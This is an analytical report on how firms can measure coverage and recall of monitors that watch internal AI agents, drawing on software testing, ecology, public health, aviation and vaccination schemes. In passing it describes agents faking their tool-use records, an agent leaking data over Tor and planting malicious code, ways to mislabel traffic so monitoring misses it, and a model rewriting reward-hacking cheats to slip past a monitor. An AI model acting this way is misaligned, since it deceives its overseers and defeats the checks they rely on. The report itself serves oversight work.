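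Matching totals don't prove the transcripts are accurate. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to fake the record of their tool use, so the commands in the transcript were not the ones they had run. METR and Redwood found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Network logs can help because the agent doesn't write them. In July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project and stopped all evaluation runs within an hour of the alert.

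The check works only if the second record is independent of the first. The logs on Anthropic's human feedback platforms would not have helped, because the setting that turned off the classifiers turned off the logs too. A computing bill leaves out agents that run on a partner's machines. Some companies may also lack good enough records to compare, since METR found that AI developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing use.

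### Sending a test through every surface

A firm can check that a control is running by sending it a harmless input that it is set to flag. The test succeeds only if the alert arrives where a reviewer would see it.

METR tried something similar in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, and it was fairly easy to change a setting so that this traffic registered as coming from somewhere else. They also report that a bug made the monitoring miss every call to a subagent, a helper that another agent starts. A test sent through a subagent would have exposed the bug immediately.

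These tests take few resources, so a firm can run them often. A weekly test limits an unnoticed outage to about a week. By comparison, Anthropic's classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms for eleven months.

But each test checks only the route it takes, so a firm needs separate tests for subagents, older models and anything else it routes differently. A partial outage is harder to detect than a full one. If the monitor reads only half of the sessions on a surface, a single test has a 50% chance of being read, in which case the firm won't notice the outage. Five tests in a row would all be read only about 3% of the time. The denominator check should come first, because nobody will send a test through a surface that isn't on the firm's list. These tests are also obvious, so a monitor could flag all of them and still miss a subtle theft.

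### Planting harmful examples

Staff can estimate recall by planting harmful transcripts and counting how many the control catches. Mutation testing in software uses the same idea.

If a firm plants 60 test cases and its control misses none, the true miss rate could still be above zero. At a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, and it would be lower at higher miss rates. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound when there are more than about 30 tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were claiming that their operations had no complications.

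Tighter bounds require more tests. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss. If the control misses in 3 of 60 tests, its estimated miss rate is 5%, but the upper bound is about 12%.

All of this assumes that the planted examples resemble real cases, and recall can depend heavily on the type of case. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that read transcripts for four types of flaw in AI benchmarks, then compared the results with human judgements. A scanner using GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the cases in which a model could have passed by guessing, but only 25% of those in which the instructions left the answer format unclear. A firm that planted only the first type would badly overestimate its recall on the second. The estimates are rough (the 25% could be anywhere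 from 13% to 51%), and newer models may do better, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Recall also depends on how hard someone tries to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's training monitor reliably detected about 90% of the known ways of cheating for reward that Anthropic tested. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected cheats while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the tested cheats fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial, which is reasonable if agents never see the monitor's reasoning. Still, publishing both results is more informative than publishing only the 90%.

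The way staff write the planted examples also affects the recall they measure. In METR's tests, monitors that could read an agent's reasoning caught 80% of bad behaviour on average, compared with 52% for those that couldn't. Planted transcripts in which the agent states its bad intentions will therefore probably overstate recall for agents that don't state theirs.

Staff should insert the examples at the start of the monitoring process and count how many the reviewers recognise at the end. The test is fair only if reviewers don't know which cases are planted. If the monitor flags 90% of the examples, a later filter keeps 80% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 75% of what they see, overall recall is 54%. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively tested its summarising and human-review stages, and that it occasionally updates its filters without checking the effect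 on recall.

### Reading what the control let through

Planted tests can only include harms that somebody thought of. To find others, staff can read a random sample of transcripts the control did not flag.

Lawyers routinely check what their document searches miss. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software often sorts them. An "elusion test" checks a random sample of the documents the software discarded for relevant ones. The law firm Hunton describes a case in which the court called such a test a reasonable way to check for documents that the agreed keywords had missed.

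ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with about 100,000 discarded documents. Reviewers read 1,078 of them and find 3 that are relevant. With 95% confidence, the discard pile contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents. The search had already found about 4,000 relevant ones, so its recall is between 83% and 99%.

That range is narrow enough to be useful because relevant documents are common, at about 3% of the collection. Harmful transcripts may be far rarer. The monitor described earlier reads 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 80. The 20 it misses are among about 999,000 unflagged transcripts, and a sample of 1,078 of these would almost certainly contain none of them. By the rule of 3, staff could then conclude only that the monitor missed fewer than about 2,800 harmful transcripts, so recall could be as low as 3%.

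They would have to read about 140,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 20. At five minutes each, that is nearly 12,000 hours, or about six years for one person. Readers also miss some flaws. Mohl and colleagues allowed for this in their own sample sizes by assuming that people catch 80% of flaws, which raises the number of transcripts needed by a quarter.

AI models can do some of the reading, but this can also be costly. METR and Redwood spent about $400,000 on AI models for their review of the Hugging Face incident, which covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries.

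A firm can reduce the reading by sampling the most suspicious transcripts more heavily. Suppose the monitor scores every transcript, and 15 of the 20 missed cases are among the 10,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. If staff read a random 2,000 of those, they will find about 3 cases. Since they read one in five, each case counts as five, which gives an estimate of 15 missed cases in that group. A random 2,000 from all the unflagged transcripts would probably contain none.

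The weakness is that the other five cases have low scores, perhaps because the agents were good at looking harmless. Staff should therefore also read some low-scoring transcripts. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches. It divides the items into groups, which gives some protection when the scores are unreliable, and samples the most likely errors more heavily within each group. But a single low-scoring case can still change the estimate a lot, because if staff read one in a thousand of those transcripts, each case they find adds 1,000 to the estimate.

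Even a well-designed sample may find too few cases. Mohl and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed flaws for a usable estimate of recall. If a tenth of transcripts had flaws, they would have had to read about 1,000 at random to find that many. They instead aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, but still had trouble finding 100 flaws. For one type of flaw, the GPT-5.4 scanner's recall could have been anywhere from 42% to 100%.

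Besides sampling unflagged transcripts, an AI company should reread some of the flags that its reviewers dismissed, since Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct ones. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* similarly warns that sampling only unreviewed documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed.

### Comparing two reviews

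Two independent reviews of the same transcripts can provide an estimate of the cases that neither found. Suppose one review finds 40 harmful cases and the other finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second review found half of the first one's cases, so its recall seems to be about 50%. If its 30 cases are half of the total, the total is 60:

**estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60**

Together the reviews found 50 different cases, so both missed about 10. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 50 to about 70.

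The estimate is too low if both reviews miss the same kinds of cases. Suppose there are 100 harmful cases, but 40 are each spread over so many transcripts that neither review could recognise them. The reviews would still find the same 40 and 30 cases, and the estimate would still be 60. The firm would think it had missed 10 cases when it had missed 50.

This error shows up in the scanners that Mohl and colleagues built to find transcripts in which the model had access to the answer. For every 100 such transcripts that people confirmed, a scanner using GPT-5.4 flagged 70, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42, and at least one of the two flagged 75, so both flagged the same 37. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 79 instead of 100, so it would account for only about 4 of the 25 transcripts that both scanners missed.

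The estimate can also be too high if the reviews tend to find different things. For unclear answer formats, one scanner flagged 25 of every 100 cases, the other flagged 45, and together they flagged 61. Because only 9 cases were flagged by both, the formula gives a total of 125 instead of 100. Both results are rough because the recall figures behind them are uncertain.

Two monitors built on the same AI model are likely to miss the same things. A better pair might be a monitor that reads transcripts and a team that works only from network logs, although some harms leave no trace in either record.

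### Counting species that nobody has seen

Ecologists have a related problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. If they caught many species only once, they have probably missed many more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs to see if any crash it. Each input is like a captured animal, and the path it takes through the code is like the animal's species.

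The chance that the next input takes a new path is roughly the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tested so far. The number of unseen paths is roughly the square of the number seen exactly once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. Böhme illustrates these formulas with a week-long test of a program that reads images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
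|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,100 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated paths not yet found | About 1,430 | About 110 |

By the end of the week, the tool had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. Earlier estimates were quite close to that total, given that they had to account for paths the tool had not yet found. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% too high, and the 24-hour estimate was about 4% too low.

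No input crashed the program. An undiscovered crash would count as a new path, so after 24 hours the chance that the next input would crash it was at most about 0.8 in a million. But Böhme cautions that these estimates apply only to inputs the tool can generate. An attacker may be able to produce others.

An AI company could apply the same formulas to types of incident. Suppose it has confirmed 200 incidents, with 6 types seen once and 3 types seen twice. The chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 3% (6 ÷ 200), and there are about 6 unseen types (6² ÷ (2 × 3)). These estimates again apply only to incidents the company's controls can detect, and they may become outdated when it starts using a new model.

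### Effective coverage

Effective coverage, a public health measure, combines use of a service with its quality, so the figure reflects some of what the service misses. *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health and nutrition* (Marsh, Muzigaba and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition that the World Health Organization and UNICEF's expert group recommended: the share of people needing a service who had a positive health outcome from it. For instance, a child with HIV who visits a clinic counts as covered only if treatment has suppressed the virus.

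The group described seven steps from needing a service to benefiting from it. The table lists its steps for childbirth care, with a possible equivalent for AI agents. The numbers are from an invented example that starts with 100 harmful transcripts.

| Childbirth care | AI agent monitoring | Transcripts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Woman is pregnant | Transcript is harmful | 100 |
| She goes to a health facility | It comes from a surface that has a monitor | 90 |
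| The facility has the staff and equipment it needs | The monitor is running and has the full record | 80 |
| She receives care | The monitor reads the transcript | 76 |
| The care meets the standards | The monitor flags it and a reviewer recognises the harm | 50 |
| She follows instructions, such as staying for checks | The responsible team acts on the alert | 40 |
| She and her baby are healthy | The response prevents the harm | 35 |

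A firm that stopped counting at the second row would report 90% coverage, although its effective coverage is 35%. The largest drop in coverage is between reading a transcript and recognising the harm.

In *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition*, Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 studies that measured health care coverage with and without an adjustment for quality. The adjustment lowered coverage by an average of 10 to 38 percentage points, depending on the service.

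Risk-weighted coverage corrects the weight each surface gets, but it still counts a transcript as covered if the monitor reads it and misses the harm. Effective coverage requires the service to work, but it counts each person in need equally, however serious the need. The firm in the earlier example, which monitored its coding but not its evaluations, had risk-weighted coverage of 50%. If every harmful transcript was equally serious, the firm's effective coverage was 30%, the same as its risk reduction.

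Effective coverage is harder to measure for AI agents than for patients. A survey can identify most pregnant women, but a firm doesn't know which transcripts are harmful, so it has to rely on planted tests and estimates. Even in health research, a review summarised by LSHTM, a public health university in London, found no study that captured every step in the sequence. The measures used between one and 127 items, so two figures with the same name may not be comparable. For services such as pregnancy check-ups, Marsh and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of care instead of the outcome, because too many other things affect the outcome.

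### What outsiders can learn from published figures

Outsiders have much less information than a firm's own staff. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (GovAI, 2026) examined what AI companies disclose about monitors that review agents' actions after the fact. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything, and that outsiders could not judge from those disclosures how well the monitoring worked overall.

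Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged planted attacks, and Charnock and colleagues give the catch rates as above 80%. Anthropic did not report how many of those attacks reached a human reviewer, which could be fewer because later filters can discard a correct flag. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious cases, this result shows little about whether the monitor catches subtle ones. For the same reason, an estimate of the total number of cases based on two reviews is too low when both reviews miss the same kinds of cases.

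GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of planted attacks that the system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make planted attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might carry out.

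Outsiders could use these figures to estimate most of the terms in the formula for risk reduction, but they would still need to know each surface's share of the expected harm. They would also need to know how long the company took to act after detecting an attack, which can matter more than detection, as OpenAI's two-week-old alert in July 2026 showed. The first recommendation depends on an accurate denominator, so companies should say which independent record they checked that denominator against.

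The fifth is the hardest for outsiders to verify, because a company can't publish its planted attacks without spoiling them as tests. Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's so they can run their own planted attacks. But results go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring.

### A specimen report

A useful report can fit on one page. The example below is a quarterly report for an imaginary firm with three surfaces. Coverage is the share of tokens on the computing bill that the monitor read. A planted test counts as detected only if a reviewer escalated it.

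| | Internal coding | Own evaluations | Contractor platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Coverage | 96% | 70% | 45% |
| Tokens with no transcript | 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Weekly test inputs that arrived | 13 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Planted tests detected | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Recall (95% range) | 90% (80–95%) | 60% (45–74%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Typical response time | 3 hours | 10 minutes | 2 days |
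| Deadline for a response | 24 hours | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
| Detections acted on by the deadline | 48 of 54 | 18 of 24 | 4 of 16 |
| Known exclusions | Agents on staff laptops that use other companies' models | Evaluations that partners run on their own machines | Voice conversations; planted tests were all in English |

The firm's overall coverage is 93% because coding dominates the total. Suppose its staff judge that coding carries 40% of the expected harm, evaluations 50% and the contractor platform 10%. Risk-weighted coverage is then 78%, and the controls remove about 47% of the expected harm. Other plausible judgements change that reduction considerably. It would be 61% if coding carried 70% and evaluations 20%, and 38% if those two shares were reversed. The firm should publish the judgement with the result so that readers can substitute their own. None of these figures includes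 the known exclusions, which could contain more risk than everything in the table.

The table also helps the firm decide what to fix. Evaluations have the most problems: two weeks in which the test input never arrived, many missing transcripts, and the lowest recall. The contractor platform's most visible weakness is low coverage, but its reviewers acted in time on only 4 of the 16 planted cases they detected. Until they respond faster, monitoring more of the platform would mostly add cases they reach too late.

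## Should pay, launches or legal duties depend on coverage?

A firm can treat low coverage as a warning, set a minimum that a product must reach before release, or reward people for raising the figure. A warning is the safest use because it only prompts someone to look at what is missing. A minimum can work if the firm also has to show that it checked the covered parts properly, as makers of flight software do. Rewards are the riskiest use. When an aid programme paid governments for each extra child they reported vaccinating, the reported increase was almost twice what household surveys found.

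### Google's guidelines

Google treats code coverage mainly as a warning. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) write on the company's testing blog that its general guideline is 60% for "acceptable", 75% for "commendable" and 90% for "exemplary". Google prefers to let each team choose its own level, based on how much damage a fault would do, how often the code changes and how long it will stay in use.

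Arguelles and colleagues think that raising coverage from 30% to 70% deserves real effort but that nobody should obsess over going from 90% to 95%. They care more about which lines the tests miss. Google's engineers see those lines when they review a change, so they can accept an untested debugging message and insist on a test for something important. Arguelles and colleagues say it is an open question whether coverage alone reduces defects. In their experience, teams that take it seriously write better code, though such teams may have been more careful to begin with.

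They also want teams to block releases that fall below their own standard, but warn that engineers may do only enough to meet it. Enforcement seems to be less strict in practice. According to The Coder Cafe's *Code Coverage*, many Google teams use a tool that warns engineers when a change would cause a large drop in coverage but doesn't block the change.

A team that blocks releases when coverage falls below a minimum has to decide what the minimum applies to. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines and its tests run 40,000 of them.

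- **All code:** A 60% minimum would block every change, however well tested, until someone wrote tests for 20,000 old lines.
- **No drop in coverage:** Deleting 1,000 well-tested lines that nobody needs would lower coverage from 40% to 39.4%, so this rule would block a harmless tidy-up.
- **New code only:** A 90% minimum would stop a change with 500 untested lines, which would lower overall coverage by only 0.2 points. It would do nothing about the 60,000 old lines.

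Arguelles and colleagues suggest at least 90% test coverage for each code change and consider 99% reasonable, but they think goals above 90% for a whole project are mostly not worth it. The equivalent for AI agents would be to require a minimum level of coverage for each new surface before it opens.

A firm can meet a coverage minimum on every surface and still not fix its main problem. The imaginary firm in the specimen report had 93% coverage overall, so it would pass a company-wide minimum of 90%. A 90% minimum for each surface would hold back its contractor platform, which had 45%. But the platform could pass by doubling its coverage, even if reviewers still acted in time on only a quarter of what they detected there. With recall at 80%, its controls would then remove 18% of the platform's expected harm, up from 9%, or less if the extra alerts slowed the reviewers further.

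### Flight software

Aviation has a much stricter minimum. According to LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis*, DO-178C, the standard aircraft makers follow to get software certified, requires 100% structural coverage, and the kind of coverage depends on how dangerous a failure would be. Level C software needs statement coverage, and Level B needs decision coverage, which is close to branch coverage. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

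Suppose reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, may deploy only if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are turning or the pilot has pressed an override.

| Test | On the ground | Wheels turning | Override | Deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough for branch coverage. MC/DC needs all four because tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 differ only in the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 differ only in the override.

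If the programmer forgot the override, the code would have only two conditions, and tests 1 to 3 would achieve full MC/DC on it. Structural coverage can't reveal the mistake because the missing condition isn't in the denominator.

DO-178C addresses this by requiring engineers to write their tests from the requirements, which list what the software should do. A requirement for the override would lead to test 4, which fails. According to Chen, each requirement needs tests of normal operation and of robustness (how the software handles abnormal conditions), and engineers must be able to trace each test to a requirement. These rules apply to the detailed, low-level requirements at Levels A, B and C, and to the high-level ones at Level D as well, which has no structural coverage minimum.

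Engineers measure coverage while running these tests, then investigate any code the tests didn't reach. If the tests are incomplete, engineers can add more based on the requirements, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* notes. If the code does something that isn't in the requirements, that is a reason to remove it. The 100% target is therefore partly a way to find missing tests and unneeded code, even though it is also a condition of certification.

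This order matters because, as in the cockpit experiments, coverage works better as a supplement to other tests than as a target. A company could reach 100% coverage by filling every gap with a test that checks very little, but DO-178C would also require it to state which requirement each test checks.

The standard also requires close attention to the denominator. An aircraft runs machine code that a compiler produces from source code, and the compiler may add instructions that match no line of that source code. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) treats tracing between the two as one of the hard parts of Level A.

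The coverage rule's effect on safety is hard to measure because aircraft makers follow it together with many other rules, and there is no similar group of airliners without it. The rule is also expensive, and it depends on a list of what the software should do, which nobody can write in full for a general-purpose AI agent. A company could still borrow the method by listing the harms its monitor is meant to catch, planting tests for each, and only then checking which surfaces and types of activity the tests never reached.

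### Microsoft's security programme

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after a Chinese state-backed group broke into its systems. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), its July progress report, describes much of the progress as percentages covered. Its best-known figure is for phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA), and the unit has changed over time. The first figure below comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users* and the second from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

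| Date | Coverage | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 92% | Employee productivity accounts |
| November 2025 | 99.6% | Employees and devices |
| July 2026 | 99.97% | User/device pairs |

Protection probably improved a lot, since a change of unit is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But readers can't tell how much of the last increase came from new protection rather than from counting differently. If a company had 500,000 user/device pairs, 99.97% coverage would leave 150 of them unprotected.

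The accounts left out of the denominator may matter more than those in it. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had entered its systems by guessing the password of an old test account without multi-factor authentication. A count of employees' accounts might well have left it out.

The July report also says that 98.7% of credentials are isolated across boundaries, that engineering defaults keep 83% of software pipelines from downloading unapproved packages, and that more than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training. Its only accuracy figure is that Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings from an AI system that looks for weaknesses. This figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many weaknesses the system missed. The post gives no figures for break-ins or the harm they caused.

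According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) counted 28 objectives. If the total hasn't changed, the summary omits the other ten.

Microsoft executives' pay also depends on security, but only slightly for the chief executive, Satya Nadella. In fiscal year 2025, security counted for 10% of his annual cash bonus, according to Microsoft's proxy statement. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so the security part was worth $750,000 at target and at most $1.5 million. He also had a salary of $2.5 million and a target stock award of $50 million that depended on revenue growth and shareholder returns. Security therefore made up a little over 1% of his total target pay.

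The board set the security score by judgement rather than a coverage formula. It gave Nadella 140% out of a possible 200%, citing the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the programme and "quantifiable progress" in all six of the programme's areas. A board using judgement can ignore a percentage that rose because someone changed the unit, but it can also easily score too generously. Nadella scored 140%, 160% and 155% in the three categories that the board judged, and 117% on financial results, which were scored by formula.

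Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% the next year, to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that lower Xbox revenue helped reduce his cash bonus. An executive can see exactly how much a point of revenue adds to their pay, but no fixed amount is attached to a point of security coverage. That may be for the best, given how much the coverage figures leave out, but it also makes Microsoft a weak test of what happens when a company ties pay to coverage.

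### Twenty dollars a child

Vaccination is a better test. The Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunisation (GAVI) paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared official reports with household surveys in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006.

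| In the 51 countries that GAVI paid | Official reports | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children immunised | 13.9 million | 7.4 million (5.7–9.2 million) |
| Payments | $290 million (actual) | $150 million (what the surveys would justify) |

*Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a University of Washington press release on the study, reports that 39 of the 51 countries overstated their increase in coverage, six of them fourfold, and eight understated it. In Niger and Mali, coverage was almost 100% in official figures but closer to 50% in surveys.

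Surveys have errors too. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) points out that parents may forget a dose, which makes survey figures too low. Official figures tend to be too high because health workers may record injections they didn't give, or count the same child twice in a mass campaign. The true figure is probably between the two.

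Lim and colleagues compared each country's gap with and without the payments, allowing for differences between countries and changes over time, and found that the payments significantly widened it. Parents' forgetfulness can't easily explain that increase. The increase doesn't prove fraud, though, and Lim suggested poor record-keeping and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets as possible causes. Clinics that had never counted carefully may also have started looking harder for doses they had left out than for doses they had counted twice.

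The scheme may still have been worth the money. It cost $290 million, and the surveys showed 7.4 million additional children vaccinated. That is about $39 per child, which could be a good price for a course of vaccines. But some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, so $39 understates the cost per child vaccinated because of GAVI. The Center for Global Development concluded that GAVI needed better checks, and perhaps penalties for persistent gaming, but that the study was no reason to give up on paying for results. This seems right for vaccination, where a surveyor can visit a household and ask. A company has no equally simple way to find out which of its agents' transcripts were harmful.

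### What the law asks for

Under Justice Department guidance, US prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme by whether it is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice, not by a minimum coverage figure. For example, they ask how the company measured whether its training was effective, and a completion rate doesn't measure that. Under the guidance, misconduct doesn't by itself prove that a programme failed, since no programme prevents all misconduct.

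Firms can't easily satisfy these questions with paperwork. Parts of TD Bank's programme looked adequate on paper, and the bank still pleaded guilty. However, prosecutors usually ask these questions after something has gone wrong, when they can read internal messages that regulators rarely see beforehand. The questions also give an honest firm little guidance on how much monitoring is enough.

Rules for AI developers likewise focus on describing and assessing safeguards. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally, and how they use outside parties to assess whether their safeguards work. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, and the code lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one option.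 Neither SB 53 nor the code sets a minimum share of agent activity that a company must monitor.

A legal minimum for coverage would be easy to understand, and it might have exposed a bank that screened 8% of its transactions. But a company could meet a 95% minimum by choosing a convenient unit or by monitoring its largest and safest surface, and legislators would struggle to keep the definition current as companies find new uses for agents. If companies instead had to disclose coverage for each surface, along the lines GovAI recommends, they would gain less from choosing a convenient total, and regulators could ask about the surfaces with low figures.

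### How strong should a reward be?

A strong reward gets attention and money for work that executives might otherwise postpone. England's waiting-time targets probably did shorten waits, and a safety team that can't give its managers a number may lose its budget to one that can. But strong rewards also create the multitask problem, because they can draw effort away from work that isn't rewarded. For AI agents, that work includes finding new surfaces and improving recall, so basing bonuses on coverage alone is probably a mistake.

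Paying for a better measure creates a different problem, because random error affects the payments. If GAVI had paid by survey, uncertainty in the surveys would have put the total anywhere from $115 million to $184 million, and some countries would have gained or lost by luck. Planted tests have the same problem. If a team's monitor has a true recall of 80% and is measured with 40 tests a quarter, it would score between 75% and 85% in about two quarters out of three, and outside that range in the rest, without any change to the monitor. A large bonus for a five-point rise would therefore mostly reward chance.

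A small reward that depends on judgement, like Microsoft's, avoids both problems but may be too weak to change anything. How well it works depends on whether the judges have evidence beyond the team's own figures.

### Who should check?

A separate team inside the company is the cheapest source of such evidence. It can compare the monitoring logs with computing bills and run planted tests, without its bonuses depending on the results. However, it knows less about the systems than the engineers who built them. It also reports to the same executives, who may not welcome a lower coverage figure just before a launch. It should at least be able to send its results to the board without the monitoring team's approval.

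An outside auditor is less exposed to that pressure and may notice things that staff take for granted. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks. But an auditor needs access to confidential transcripts, and few organisations have the skills to do the work. A company that chooses its own auditor also has a reason to prefer a lenient one, just as an online shop does when it chooses a scanning service. A regulator could remove this incentive by assigning auditors.

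Audits also go out of date. Microsoft's July report says the company learned that protections last only when a company validates them continuously, and that periodic audits are not enough. An audit in March provides little evidence about how a monitor works after engineers reconfigure it in April. An auditor might therefore do better to check that the company's own weekly tests are honest than to test the monitor once a year.

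Unannounced tests are harder to prepare for, and they can be infrequent if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a clinic earns $20 for each child it falsely reports, and surveyors visit one clinic in ten and catch every false report there. If a clinic that is caught has to repay the $20 and pay a fine, cheating stops being profitable when the fine reaches $180, because a 10% chance of losing $200 cancels the $20 gain. However, the fine would also penalize clinics with honest but disorganized records, which are probably in the places that most need the money.

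Another drawback of testing AI monitoring is that reviewers who know many alerts are drills may treat a real one as a drill. The company can reduce this risk by keeping planted tests realistic and requiring the same first response to every alert, such as pausing the agent. But each pause interrupts real work, so the company would have to limit how many drills trigger one.

### Publishing the denominator

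Publishing the denominator takes little effort and would expose several of the tricks described so far. Anyone comparing Microsoft's reports can see that the unit for sign-in protection changed, because Microsoft named the unit each time. If a company published only "99.97% protected", outsiders couldn't tell whether the unit had changed.

One objection to publishing coverage details is that a list of unmonitored surfaces would help attackers, and possibly AI agents that read it. A company could publish broad categories and give the full list to an auditor, but the public would then have to trust the auditor about the details, which matter most.

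The other objection is that tying rewards to coverage can discourage people from looking for unmonitored activity. Suppose a company monitors 95 of its 100 known units of agent activity and an engineer discovers 20 more that nobody monitors. Coverage falls from 95% to 79%, although the company is no less safe than the day before and now knows where to look. If launches or bonuses depend on the published figure, the discovery costs the engineer's colleagues money, and the next engineer may decide not to look. Reporting both figures for a year, 95% on the old list and 79% on the new one, would show readers that coverage fell because the company found more activity, not because it monitored less. The company could also leave newly found units out of the bonus formula for that year, or pay the engineer for finding them.
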